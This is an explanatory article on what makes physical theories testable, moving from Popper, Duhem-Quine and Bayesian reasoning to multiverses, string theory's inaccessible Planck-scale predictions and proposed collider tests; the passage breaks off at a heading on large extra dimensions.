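# Testable and untestable theories in physics: string theory, unreachable universes and consciousness without physical effects

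## What it means for a theory to be testable

A scientific theory is testable when it implies something that an observation could support or contradict. Most theories in physics meet this condition, but some prominent ones may not. String theory, which holds that particles are vibrating strings or loops in a spacetime with extra dimensions, makes its most distinctive predictions about distances far too small for any existing instrument to probe. Several theories in cosmology imply that there are universes from which no signal may ever reach us. Epiphenomenalism, a view in the philosophy of mind, holds that physical events cause conscious experiences but the experiences cause nothing, so no instrument could detect them. Critics have called each of these untestable, but the reasons for believing or doubting a theory depend on whether testing it would require an instrument that nobody can build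 or whether no instrument could test it at all.

A theory is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. It is testable in principle if it predicts something that the laws of physics allow us to observe, even if no one can observe it yet.

### Popper's criterion

In the lecture *Science* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper described how he arrived at the standard of testability that physicists still quote most. In Vienna in 1919, his friends admired Karl Marx, Sigmund Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler, whose theories seemed able to explain everything. Popper came to see this as a weakness. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives up his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both actions by feelings of inferiority, since the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second needed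 to prove that he dared to attempt a rescue. Freud's theory could explain the first man's action by repression and the second's by sublimation. Popper could think of no human behaviour that would have counted against either theory.

By contrast, Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity, implied that the Sun bends passing starlight, so that stars close to the Sun in the sky should look slightly displaced outward. During the 1919 eclipse, Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed such stars, and comparing the images with night-time photographs of the same stars showed the shift. If there had been no shift, the theory would have failed. Popper added in a footnote that an older picture of light as a stream of projectiles gives about half the shift, so the test depended on the shift's size as well as its existence.

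Popper concluded from this contrast that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, and that a confirmation counts only when the prediction could easily have failed. He did not conclude that unfalsifiable ideas are false or useless, and he thought Freud and Adler had seen important things. The historian Helge Kragh stressed this at a 2015 workshop in Munich, held after the cosmologist George Ellis and the astronomer Joseph Silk complained that theorists were exempting string theory and theories of other universes from experimental testing. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science*, Kragh said that Popper called speculation without testable predictions "metaphysics" and still valued it because it might become testable later.

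### Theories meet observation in groups

Refuting a theory is harder than the eclipse story suggests. A law of physics yields a prediction only in combination with auxiliary hypotheses: extra assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and the other forces at work. Let T be the theory, A the auxiliary hypotheses and O the predicted observation. The logic, which the philosopher Donald Gillies sets out in much this form, then runs:

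If T and A are both true, O happens.
O does not happen.
Therefore T and A are not both true.

Nothing in these lines settles whether T or A is at fault.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued at the start of the twentieth century that an experiment tests a group of assumptions together, and he used a famous experiment on light as an example. Newton's theory that light consists of fast projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the two speeds and found that light travels more slowly in water. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem argued that this result refuted only the combination of the projectile theory with other assumptions, including those about how water and air attract and repel the projectiles, although many took it to refute the theory itself. He thought that physicists with enough interest could have built a projectile theory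 that agreed with Foucault's result. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to locate an illness from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a broken watch apart and inspect each wheel.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, rejected the belief that each meaningful statement can be translated, on its own, into statements about immediate experience. He extended Duhem's point from physics to everything people believe, including logic and mathematics. Someone determined to believe that there are brick houses on Elm Street could keep doing so after seeing none there, by deciding that they had taken a wrong turn or were hallucinating. Philosophers call the combined view the Duhem-Quine thesis.

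Such rescues are sometimes good science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* compares two cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth planet would have to be, and astronomers discovered Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, closer to the Sun. But Vulcan does not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory, which general relativity corrected.

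Popper knew that a theory's defenders can always save it by adding an assumption, and he held that doing so lowers its scientific standing. But an assumption that makes a new testable prediction differs from one that only explains away a failure. In the Neptune case, astronomers could test the added assumption by searching the patch of sky where calculation placed the planet.

### Laudan's objection to a single line

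Popper wanted a boundary between science and everything else. In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983), Larry Laudan argued that no one had found one and that the search was probably futile. Laudan held that an adequate criterion must agree with the clear cases of science and non-science, and must mark a difference in how well evidence supports scientific and non-scientific beliefs. It must also give necessary and sufficient conditions, or it will leave some theories unclassified.

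Falsifiability does badly by these standards. A flat-Earther who names an observation that would change their mind has a falsifiable theory, and so a scientific one by Popper's criterion. Popper excluded astrology because its forecasts were too vague to fail, but an astrologer who makes a precise forecast meets his criterion, even if the forecast is wrong. The criterion is also hard to apply to statements of existence, such as "there are atoms", because a search that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place.

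One reply is that testability comes in degrees, with physics high on the scale and astrology low. Laudan answered that Popper's own account of degrees can compare two theories only when one entails the other. His more important objection was that testability depends on what a theory means and does not show whether anyone should believe it. The alternatives were no better. If science is whatever people have tested well, then the carpenter's claim that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint has a stronger claim to be called science than much of cosmology.

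Not everyone accepted this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* describes a series of replies, gathered in an edited volume, and a later revival of the subject. The demand for necessary and sufficient conditions is strict, and many useful categories don't meet it. Massimo Pigliucci, who wrote one of the replies, nevertheless agrees with Laudan about Popper. He reminded the physicists in Munich that people have repeatedly falsified astrology and it still isn't a science. Laudan proposed dropping the question of what is scientific and asking instead what makes a belief well founded. We can ask this about string theory or other universes without first deciding whether to call them scientific.

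### Measuring support with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives Laudan's question a numerical form. For two theories T1 and T2 and an observation E, its odds form is:

P(T1 given E) / P(T2 given E) = [P(T1) / P(T2)] × [P(E given T1) / P(E given T2)]

The left side gives the odds between the theories after the observation. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which are the odds before the observation. The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one theory divided by its probability under the other.

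Suppose that T1 gives a certain flash in a detector a probability of 90% and T2 gives it 30%, so the likelihood ratio is 3. If these are the only two candidates and the prior odds of T1 to T2 are 1 to 4, T1 starts at 20%. A flash changes the odds to 3 to 4 and raises T1 to about 43%. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* works through the same figures for a medical test, and notes that probabilities of 60% and 20% would have had the same effect, since only the ratio matters. Repeated modest evidence adds up quickly, as a second independent flash brings the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%, and a third brings them to 27 to 4, or 87%.

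A third theory adds to T1 the claim that a second world exists which never affects ours. It also gives the flash a probability of 90%, because the second world has no influence on the detector. The likelihood ratio between this theory and T1 is therefore 1, so no number of flashes can change the odds between them. The flashes do raise the odds of both theories against T2. This is evidence for T1, which both include, but not for the second world.

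Much of what Popper said about testability follows from Bayes' rule. If we observe something a theory rules out, the theory's probability falls to zero. A risky prediction is one that rival theories make improbable, so if it succeeds, the likelihood ratio strongly favors the theory that made it. Freud's theory, as Popper described it, explains a man trying to drown a child just as well as a man trying to save one, so neither case supports it.

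The rule also shows how to divide blame in Duhem's problem. Suppose a physicist gives a theory a 90% probability and an independent auxiliary hypothesis 60%. If both are true, an effect must appear; otherwise it has a 50% chance of appearing. If the effect doesn't appear, the theory's probability falls from 90% to 78%, and the auxiliary hypothesis's from 60% to 13%. Astronomers in the 1840s reasoned this way about Uranus, though less explicitly, since they had far more confidence in Newton's theory than in the completeness of their list of planets.

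When the likelihood ratio is 1, any disagreement is about the prior odds, which Bayes' rule does not supply. People defend their prior odds by appealing to simplicity or to past experience with similar theories. The philosopher Richard Dawid has proposed that facts about the research process can count as well.

### Four situations

Physicists have already tested some claims, such as the claim that gravity bends starlight. The likelihood ratios for these claims are known, and any remaining argument is about auxiliary hypotheses.

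Other theories are testable in principle, but nobody can yet make the observations that would count for or against them. The physicist David Gross put string theory in this group at the Munich workshop. Scientific American's *Is String Theory Science?* (2015) reports his view that strings are potentially detectable, whereas other universes probably cannot be observed even in principle. Judgments about what is possible in principle have also been wrong. According to the magazine Symmetry, prominent philosophers in the nineteenth century judged atoms untestable in principle. That objection collapsed after Einstein explained the jiggling of pollen grains in water by the impact of water molecules.

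A testable theory can also have implications that we cannot check. General relativity describes how particles move inside a black hole, but an astronaut who fell in to observe them could not send a report back out. In *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, the cosmologist Max Tegmark (2007) argues that other universes are likewise predictions of certain theories, and that a theory is falsifiable as long as we can test at least one of its predictions. Probability theory supports part of this argument. If a theory implies that something unreachable exists, its existence is at least as probable as the theory, so if evidence raises the theory's probability to 43%, the probability that the thing exists must be at least 43%.

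However, anyone can construct a rival theory in which general relativity holds everywhere outside black holes and space ends at their edges. Both theories predict the same observations for anyone who stays outside, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the case for the interior depends on the prior odds. The rival needs an extra rule to stop the equations at a surface where, according to general relativity, nothing special happens to space, and most physicists consider that addition unjustified.

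Tegmark gives the example of a falsifiable theory of 666 parallel universes, none of which contains oxygen. Detecting oxygen here refutes it, but only because the theory makes a claim about our own universe. If the theory instead says that all 666 contain oxygen, it survives, as does a version with 667, and no observation can distinguish the two. His more serious example is the "open universe" model, in which space has a particular kind of curvature. Hot and cold spots in the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the sky, vary in size from one region of the universe to another. Cosmologists reject the model at 99.9% confidence because, if it were true, fewer than one region in a thousand would show spots as large as those we see. A theory of many regions needs a measure, a rule for assigning probabilities among them, to make this kind of prediction.

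Finally, a theory may contain a posit without effects, meaning something that exists according to the theory but does not change the probability of any observation. Tegmark describes an example in which, if there is one endlessly inflating multiverse, there may be infinitely many others completely disconnected from it. These would add no new kinds of world and would not alter the probabilities of what anyone sees. Deleting such a posit makes the theory shorter without changing its predictions, so the trimmed version starts with an advantage. It lacks that advantage in the case of black holes, where the trimmed version is the one with the extra rule.

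### What can cut a world off

If the Sun went dark this instant, nobody on Earth could know for about eight minutes, because no signal travels faster than light. Light from an event spreads out as a growing sphere. The event's future light cone includes every place the sphere will ever reach, from the moment the light arrives onward, and the event can affect nothing outside it. The growing sphere appears as a cone in diagrams that draw space as a flat sheet and time as height. The event's past light cone contains everything that could have affected it. Two regions are causally disconnected when no signal can pass between them. The Sun and the Earth are causally disconnected only for the next eight minutes, but two distant regions can be disconnected forever if the space between them grows fast enough.

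A multiverse is a collection of regions or worlds that includes the universe we observe. Tegmark sorts multiverses into four levels by how much their worlds differ. Sorting them by what separates the worlds is more useful for questions about testing.

| What cuts the other worlds off | What the worlds are | Whether a signal can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Regions of our own space too far away to see, with the same laws and different starting conditions | Not now; later from some regions, but never from others if cosmic expansion keeps accelerating |
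| Inflating space | Bubbles in which a rapid early expansion stopped, perhaps with different particles and constants | Never for a signal sent today; two neighbouring bubbles might have collided early on |
| Quantum decoherence | Branches of a single quantum state, one for each outcome of a measurement | Never in practice, though the laws of physics permit a test on a perfectly isolated system |
| No shared spacetime | Separate inflating multiverses, or worlds with other fundamental equations | Never |

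Tegmark explains that in the inflating case, even a traveller moving at the speed of light for ever would not reach a neighbouring bubble, because the space in between expands faster than the traveller can cross it.

Before a quantum measurement, the alternatives open to a particle can reinforce or cancel each other, which is called interference. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of the measurement then occurs, each in its own branch. On rival views, the quantum state collapses and leaves one outcome. Stray light and air molecules spread information about the outcome into the surroundings, a process called decoherence. After that, no practical experiment can make the branches interfere, even though no distance separates them.

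Quantum branches differ from the other kinds of unreachable universe because the laws of physics do not forbid bringing them back together. In a thought experiment that David Deutsch published in 1985, an observer in a sealed laboratory measures an atom's spin and sends out a note stating only whether she saw a definite result. An interference test is then performed on the whole laboratory. Časlav Brukner explains in *On the quantum measurement problem* (2015) that the test gives one fixed output if the branches persist, and either of two outputs with equal probability if the state collapsed. A run of identical outputs would count heavily against collapse, but *The view from a Wigner bubble* (2020) points out that this result would not favour many worlds over other interpretations without collapse. In *Observational Consequences of Many-Worlds Quantum Theory* (1999), Don Page doubted that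 anyone could perform the experiment before the year 2100, if ever.

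## String theory at the Planck scale: a definite prediction out of reach

Modern physics rests on two theories that do not fit together. The Standard Model describes the known particles and every force except gravity. It is a quantum theory, so it gives probabilities for what happens when particles collide. General relativity describes gravity and contains no quantum effects. Physicists can usually use one and ignore the other, because gravity between individual particles is extremely weak and quantum effects on planets are negligible. *String Theory and General Methodology* (Johansson and Matsubara, 2009) names black holes and the very early universe as two situations where both gravity and quantum effects matter. Physicists have no method for calculating the two together.

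When physicists treat gravity as a quantum force like the others, their calculations give infinite answers. Infinities also appear in the Standard Model, where particles interact at single points, but theorists can remove those by setting a limited number of quantities, such as the electron's mass and charge, to their measured values. With gravity, each more accurate calculation brings new infinities, and removing them all would take infinitely many measurements.

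String theory replaces point particles with strings. Because a string has length, the interaction when two strings join spreads over a small region, and the infinities disappear. A string can vibrate in many ways, like a violin string, and from a distance each way of vibrating looks like a particle with a certain mass and spin (its built-in angular momentum). According to Caltech's *String Theory Emerges from "Almost Nothing"*, a photon is the lowest vibration of a string with loose ends, and a graviton, the hypothetical particle that carries gravity, is the lowest vibration of a closed loop.

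String theory grew out of work on the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. In 1968 Gabriele Veneziano wrote down a formula for collisions between particles that feel this force, and others soon realised that the formula described vibrating strings. A better theory of the strong force later replaced the string description. The string equations also contained a massless particle with two units of spin, which had no place among the strongly interacting particles. In 1974 Joël Scherk and John Schwarz pointed out that a graviton would have exactly these properties. Gravity is therefore a consequence of string theory, and many physicists took this as a reason to study the theory.

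String theory's equations are consistent only if spacetime has ten dimensions. We observe four, so string theorists usually assume that the other six are curled up too small to notice. Richard Feynman wondered why exactly six should curl up, rather than one or all ten. Johansson and Matsubara ask whether a follower of Popper should regard the assumption as an excuse. They conclude that nobody can say yet, because the answer depends on whether someone finds an independent test of the number of dimensions.

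### The tower of heavier particles

The known particles correspond to the lowest vibrations of a string. The higher vibrations are heavier particles, and there are infinitely many of them. In the simplest case their masses follow the rule

Mₙ² = n × Mₛ², with n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Here Mₛ is the string scale, the one quantity that sets the size of everything in the theory. The known particles belong to n = 0, since their masses are practically zero compared with Mₛ. The next four levels have masses of 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2 times Mₛ. The highest spin rises by one unit per level for strings with loose ends and by two for closed loops.

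A powerful enough collider could reveal this tower. When two particles collide at an energy matching the mass of a heavier one, they can briefly form it, and the collision rate peaks. The directions of the debris show the heavier particle's spin. As physicists raised the energy through the string scale, they would see one peak after another, at the predicted spacing and with steadily higher spins. Strings also make violent deflections very rare at high energy. *Strings from Almost Nothing* (Cheung, Remmen and colleagues, 2025) mainly derives string scattering formulas from a few general assumptions, but it also describes this fall-off as faster than any power of the energy, whereas in a theory of point particles the fall-off has a limit.

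These observations would be direct evidence for strings because they would be improbable under rival theories. A theory of point particles can include a few extra heavy particles, but physicists have to add each one by hand, and nothing in the theory makes their masses follow the rule. The pattern alone would not be conclusive, because the particles Veneziano was describing roughly follow it, and they turned out to be quarks bound together. A convincing test would need to find the exact spacing and involve gravity, which is why Cheung and colleagues state the prediction in terms of gravitational scattering.

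The prediction also depends on the auxiliary hypothesis that strings interact weakly at these energies. Quevedo (2016), in *Is String Phenomenology an Oxymoron?*, says that if they interact strongly, theorists mostly don't understand the theory well enough to predict anything. He considers the assumption reasonable because the measured strengths of the known forces tend to decrease as energy rises.

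### The size of the collider

Seeing smaller things takes higher energies. The energy at which quantum effects of gravity become strong follows from three constants of nature, the speed of light c, Newton's gravitational constant G and Planck's constant ħ:

Planck energy = √(ħc⁵/G) ≈ 1.22 × 10¹⁹ GeV.

The Planck energy is roughly the chemical energy in a full tank of petrol. The difficulty is giving that much energy to a pair of particles. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva guides protons around a 27-kilometre ring of superconducting magnets (CERN, *The Large Hadron Collider*). Its design collision energy is 14 TeV, or 1.4 × 10⁴ GeV (Physics Today, *Supersized LHC proposed as next generation collider*, 2013). The Planck energy is about 9 × 10¹⁴ times higher.

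With magnets of a given strength, the size of the ring has to grow in proportion to the energy, because more energetic protons are harder to bend. So a Planck-energy ring with the same magnetic field would measure

27 km × 8.7 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁶ km ≈ 2,500 light years

around, and about 800 light years across. A proton would need 2,500 years for one lap. Caltech's announcement speaks of a collider the size of a galaxy, which is an exaggeration on this reckoning, since the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years wide. But the calculation also flatters the machine. Protons radiate energy as they turn, and in this ring they would lose it far too fast ever to reach the Planck energy.

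Better technology could shrink the collider, but even a 2,000-fold reduction would leave a ring more than a light year around. An improvement that large has happened before. In 1954 Enrico Fermi estimated that reaching 3 TeV would take a ring 8,000 kilometres in radius. The Large Hadron Collider did it in 2010 with a radius of about 4 kilometres, as Scientific American's *Next-Gen Particle Accelerators to Surpass Large Hadron Collider* recounts. Fermi's estimate was too large because he had imagined protons hitting a stationary target, which wastes most of their energy, and had underestimated future magnets. Engineers cannot repeat the gain from colliding two beams, because the Large Hadron Collider already does so.

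Field strength is also limited, because empty space itself breaks down above about 4.4 × 10⁹ tesla (some 500 million times the field of the collider's magnets) or the equivalent electric field. *Colliders or Bust* (2022) estimates that a Planck-energy collider working close to this limit would be around 10¹⁰ metres in size, while *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018) puts it at about a tenth of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Both repeat a 1990s judgement that building one is "not an inconceivable task for an advanced technological society".

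Even that society would have trouble supplying the energy, because only a tiny fraction of proton collisions would probe the Planck scale. *SETI at Planck Energy* (2015), a paper on whether astronomers could notice an alien civilisation doing this experiment, estimates that one such collision would require about 70 times the energy released by converting the whole Sun into energy. Spread over a million years, that is the output of a billion Suns, and a thousand useful collisions would take a thousand times more.

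The laws of physics may not allow such a machine. *Is the Planck Momentum Attainable?* conjectures that accelerators built on electric and magnetic fields cannot exceed about 10¹⁴ GeV, 100,000 times less than needed. Hypothetical matter strong enough to close the gap would be so dense that even a cubic centimetre of it would collapse under its own gravity. If the conjecture is right, the tower is testable in principle only if the string scale is lower or there is some other way to observe the tower.

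The string scale may well be lower than the Planck scale. Cheung and colleagues place the tower "at or below the Planck scale", and nothing known fixes the string scale exactly. *Fundamental or Composite?* (Faraggi, 2026) discusses models in which it is near 10¹⁸ GeV, which would reduce the ring to about 200 light years. Quevedo mentions the much luckier possibility of a string scale of a few TeV, where existing or planned colliders could find the first levels of the tower. Searches so far have found none.

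### The landscape

At energies that experiments can reach, string theory's predictions have to be about the properties of the known particles and perhaps some new ones. Those properties depend on the sizes and shapes of the six curled-up dimensions. For about twenty years theorists had no good way to calculate what fixes those sizes and shapes. If nothing fixed them, the sizes could vary freely, and the theory would imply long-range forces that experiments have ruled out.

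The solution came from fluxes, which resemble magnetic fields threaded through the holes in the curled-up space. Fluxes come in whole-number units and give some sizes and shapes of that space more energy than others. We can picture this energy as the height of a terrain, where the extra dimensions settle into a valley. Each valley is a vacuum, a stable or long-lived state with its own particles, forces and constants. Changing the numbers of flux units changes the terrain. String theorists call the whole set of vacua the landscape.

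The figure of 10⁵⁰⁰ vacua comes from counting the choices. The physicist Douglas (2004), in *Basic results in Vacuum Statistics*, gives the simple version: if there are 500 independent features with about ten settings each, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations. His more careful estimate is

number of vacua ≈ (2πL)^(K/2) / (K/2)!

where K is the number of different fluxes and L limits how much flux the space can hold. The formula is the volume of a ball in K dimensions. Each choice of fluxes is a list of K whole numbers, so it marks a point on a grid, and the volume of the ball approximates the number of grid points inside it. Douglas takes K to be typically between 100 and 400, and L between 500 and 5,000. The lowest values give about 10¹¹⁰ vacua and the highest about 10⁵²⁵, so the famous number lies near the top of a very wide range.

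It is also not a count of worlds like ours. *Inflation and String Theory* (Baumann and McAllister, 2014) points out that the calculation settles only some of the sizes and shapes, and counts only states with supersymmetry, an exact pairing between two classes of particle that our world lacks. Many of these states may have no counterpart once the missing effects are included. Other estimates are far larger. In *Big Numbers in String Theory*, Schellekens (2016) cites one of 10²⁷²⁰⁰⁰. He recalls that he and two colleagues put the number 10¹⁵⁰⁰ in a 1986 paper to persuade string theorists that the theory had no unique solution, because many still expected one. When another physicist announced a new family of solutions in 1985, a leading figure at CERN said that the paper had to be wrong because string theory is unique.

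Suppose that, of the string theory vacua that agree with everything we know, 10⁴⁰ contain some new particle within reach of the next collider and 10²⁰ do not. Douglas argues that failing to find the particle would not refute string theory, even though most of these vacua contain it, because 10²⁰ vacua would remain. Nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from the counts alone, because the vacua may not be equally probable.

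A smaller landscape could still yield predictions. In another of Douglas's examples, 10¹⁶⁰ vacua have the new particle, 10¹⁰⁰ lack it, and about one vacuum in 10¹²⁰ has the energy of empty space that astronomers measure. We would then expect about 10⁴⁰ vacua with the measured energy and the particle, and almost certainly none with that energy but without the particle, so its absence would count heavily against string theory. This kind of elimination probably fails with 10⁵⁰⁰ vacua. Douglas guesses that one vacuum in 10²⁴⁰ might reproduce the Standard Model, which would leave some 10²⁶⁰ candidates that could differ in properties nobody has measured yet.

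The tower avoids this problem because strings vibrate in every vacuum. String theory therefore makes its clearest prediction at energies we cannot reach, while the landscape makes its predictions at accessible energies less definite.

### Whether the theory is too vague to be wrong

The mathematical physicist Peter Woit criticised string theory in his 2006 book *Not Even Wrong*. In *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*, Wolchover (2026) summarises his complaint that the strings and extra dimensions are too small to detect, probably ever, so experiments cannot show that the theory is false. The physicist Lee Smolin made a related case, also in 2006. According to Cartwright and Frigg, in *String theory under scrutiny*, Smolin and other critics argue that string theory's potentially testable features, such as supersymmetry, also occur in other theories, while the features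 unique to it give either no precise prediction or one beyond current technology.

In *Particle physics*, the particle theorist Senjanović (2025) argues that string theory has never made an unambiguous prediction. He cites Feynman's view that a physicist should guess a law, compute its consequences and compare them with experiment. If the computation is vague enough, a skilful person can make any result look expected. Senjanović contrasts string theory with the Standard Model, which predicted a W boson mass near 80 GeV before anyone had found the particle. The Standard Model also implied that neutrinos have no mass, which turned out to be false. He wants theories that can fail this plainly, and he blames string theory's vagueness on its enormous number of vacua.

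Faraggi answers that by this standard quantum field theory, the framework behind the Standard Model, has no predictive power either. It doesn't determine which particles exist. Physicists learned that from experiments, and they also had to measure about twenty numbers in the Standard Model that could have taken infinitely many values. Quevedo adds that quantum field theory in general makes only a handful of predictions, such as the existence of antiparticles, and that nearly all its successes belong to particular models built within it. On this view, string theory is also a framework, and physicists should test a particular vacuum.

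This is a good answer to the claim that a theory with many solutions cannot be scientific. String theory would even do better than field theory in one respect, since the properties of each vacuum are fixed, with no numbers to adjust. But physicists found a field theory that matches the world, and its prediction for the magnetism of the electron agrees with experiment to eleven decimal places. By contrast, Quevedo conceded in 2016 that there was not a single fully realistic string model, and Faraggi wrote ten years later that theorists still cannot reliably calculate the masses of the known particles from string theory.

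The tower is a more direct answer to Senjanović. Cheung and colleagues call it a "sharp prediction", and a theory that implies a particular sequence of masses and spins is not compatible with everything. The tower is little help against Woit's objection, which is about distance, and Cheung and colleagues themselves say that experiments may never settle the matter. The theory behind the prediction is also unfinished. Dawid writes in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence* that decades of intense work have not come close to producing a complete theory of quantum gravity.

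The philosophers Cartwright and Frigg prefer to judge string theory as a research programme, a body of ideas that should improve over time. They credit it with progress towards unifying gravity and quantum mechanics but find it largely stagnant in most other respects. They conclude that without successful predictions there is little reason to think it true. They would still let people work on it, because young programmes deserve some patience.

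### How long other predictions had to wait

String theorists often respond to demands for evidence by pointing out that physicists have waited a long time for it before. Quevedo mentions the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the field that gives other particles mass, and gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime. The neutrino, a particle that passes through almost everything, is another common example.

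| Prediction | Proposed | Detected | Wait | What experimenters had lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrino | 1930 | 1956 | 26 years | A nuclear reactor, to supply enough neutrinos |
| Higgs boson | 1964 | 2012 | 48 years | A collider with enough energy |
| Gravitational waves | 1916 | 2015 | 99 years | Lasers and mirrors able to register a movement far smaller than a proton |

String theory has been a candidate theory of gravity since 1974, so its 52-year wait is not exceptional. The examples also show how badly physicists can misjudge what is measurable. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated how rarely neutrinos interact and concluded that there was no practical way to observe one. They did not foresee reactors that would send trillions of neutrinos through every square centimetre of a detector each second. Einstein had no idea how to detect gravitational waves, but a year after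 predicting them he described the process that makes lasers work. Quevedo notes that physicists took about 40 years to build a laser, and several more decades to detect the waves with lasers.

The gap in energy is much larger for string theory. When Peter Higgs and others proposed their particle in 1964, the best accelerators produced collisions of about 8 GeV. The Large Hadron Collider was running at 8,000 GeV when it found the particle 48 years later, a thousandfold increase. Reaching the Planck energy would require five more thousandfold increases, which would take about 240 years at the same pace, and the pace has slowed. A proposed successor with a ring of 80 to 100 kilometres would reach 100,000 GeV, only about seven times the Large Hadron Collider's design energy.

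The older predictions also had evidence behind them while physicists waited. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino to account for energy that seemed to vanish in certain radioactive decays. Gravitational waves follow from general relativity, which had passed the eclipse test by 1919. The Higgs boson belonged to a theory that had correctly predicted the masses of the W and Z bosons, and without something like it that theory would have broken down at around 1 TeV. Experimenters therefore had good reason to expect a discovery and knew roughly how far they had to look. String theory reproduces gravity, which was already known, but it has made no successful new prediction to justify the wait.

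Besides, these three examples are all successes. Physicists have also spent decades looking for proton decay, cosmic strings (long, thin concentrations of energy left over from the early universe) and dark matter particles, and Quevedo lists all of these searches among those that have found nothing. A theory can be true despite a long wait, but to treat the wait as encouraging, we would need to know how many predictions that waited this long turned out to be wrong.

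## Observations that could count against string theory now

An experiment could also count against string theory by finding something that no string model can produce. Such a discovery might not require energies near the string scale and could come from an existing collider, a laboratory bench or a telescope. The swampland is the set of low-energy theories that cannot come from any theory of quantum gravity, and a swampland conjecture is a proposed rule about which theories belong to it. Lehnert (2025), in *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Swampland*, explains that theorists find these rules by looking for features that all well-understood string vacua share, or by reasoning about black holes and other cases where gravity and quantum theory both matter. They have proved some of the rules in special cases, but none in general.

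An unproved rule is an auxiliary hypothesis, so if someone finds a particle that it forbids, physicists can reject the rule and keep string theory. The surer we are that the rule follows from string theory, the more the discovery counts against the theory.

### A lone family of five particles

The weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, acts on particles in groups called multiplets. A particle that emits or absorbs a W boson turns into another member of its multiplet, whose electric charge is one unit higher or lower. The electron and its neutrino form a multiplet of two, and no known matter particle belongs to a larger one.

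Baumgart, Christeas and colleagues (2024), in *How to Falsify String Theory at a Collider*, argue that string theory probably cannot produce the Standard Model with one large multiplet (a set of versions of one particle) as the only addition. In many string models, a matter particle is a string whose two ends lie on surfaces called D-branes. Each end can carry one label that the weak force acts on, which is either up or down. A string with one such label comes in two versions, which form a multiplet of two. A string with two labels can form a multiplet of at most three (both up, one of each, and both down). A multiplet of five would need four labels, but a string can carry at most two because it has only two ends.

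Strongly interacting strings can bind together into objects with more ends, but the largest multiplet theorists have found in F-theory, a version of string theory that covers strong interactions, has four members. A new force could also bind particles into composites that form larger multiplets, as the strong force binds quarks into protons, but it would also make composites of similar or lower mass that form smaller multiplets. Baumgart and colleagues therefore specify a multiplet of five or more members with no other new particles around it. Their rule applies only well below the string scale, because they expect multiplets of every size near that scale.

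The members of a five-member multiplet would have charges of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Charged members would be heavier than the neutral one by about 166 MeV (0.166 GeV) times the square of their charge. They would decay in steps to the neutral member, usually releasing a pion at each step with too little energy for the search to pick up. For a multiplet with n members, a particle of charge 1 lives on average for as long as light takes to travel

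44 cm / (n² − 1),

which is 1.8 centimetres for n = 5.

A particle this short-lived would leave an unusual track in ATLAS, one of the two large general-purpose detectors at the Large Hadron Collider. The innermost part of ATLAS has four layers of silicon sensors, between 3.3 and 12.3 centimetres from the beam, and the next set of sensors starts at 30 centimetres. If a charged particle crosses all four layers and then decays, its track stops there, because the detector cannot see the neutral member it decays into. If the average path is 1.8 centimetres, only about one particle in 800 gets as far as 12.3 centimetres. Faster particles are more likely to get that far, partly because time dilation makes them live longer as measured in the detector.

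The ATLAS team had already searched for disappearing tracks while looking for the wino, a hypothetical supersymmetric particle in a multiplet of three. They expected about three events from ordinary processes and found three. Baumgart and colleagues simulated how many events a lone multiplet of five would have added, and concluded with 95% confidence that it must be heavier than 675 GeV. Their simplified method may overstate the limit, since it gives 735 GeV for the wino, while the ATLAS team's analysis gives 660 GeV. Baumgart and colleagues project that the upgraded collider, with about 22 times as much data, could test masses up to 750 to 800 GeV.

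The best reason to expect such a multiplet is that its neutral member could be dark matter. In the hot early universe, these particles would have destroyed each other in pairs until expansion separated the survivors, and the number left over depends on their mass. The mass must be about 14 TeV to match the amount of dark matter that astronomers infer. The collider would have to make the particles in pairs, which takes 28 TeV, twice its design energy. Baumgart and colleagues think dark matter detectors and telescopes have a better chance and could explore much of the relevant range within a decade.

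Finding the multiplet would rule out every string vacuum that theorists have constructed so far, but not necessarily string theory. Baumgart and colleagues acknowledge that they "do not (yet) have a no-go theorem", meaning a proof that no string vacuum can contain the lone multiplet. Suppose a physicist gives string theory a probability of 50%, is 90% sure that string theory, if true, forbids the multiplet, and gives the multiplet a 1% chance of existing if nothing forbids it. Finding it would then lower the probability of string theory to 9%. If the physicist were only 50% sure that string theory forbids the multiplet, the probability would fall to 33%. Even with 90% confidence, a search that excluded the multiplet at every mass would raise the probability only to 50.2%, because the multiplet was unlikely to exist even if string theory is false.

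The Higgs boson offers a similar but weaker test. *Experimental Particle Physics Priorities 2025* (DeMont, Faraggi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Higgs is a fundamental particle in all the string models that roughly reproduce the known particle masses. If experiments showed that it is a composite of smaller particles, physicists would have to discard many of these models. Nobody has built a string model with a composite Higgs, but DeMont and colleagues allow that one may exist. They would treat the discovery as a reason to build different models.

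### Extra dimensions large enough to notice

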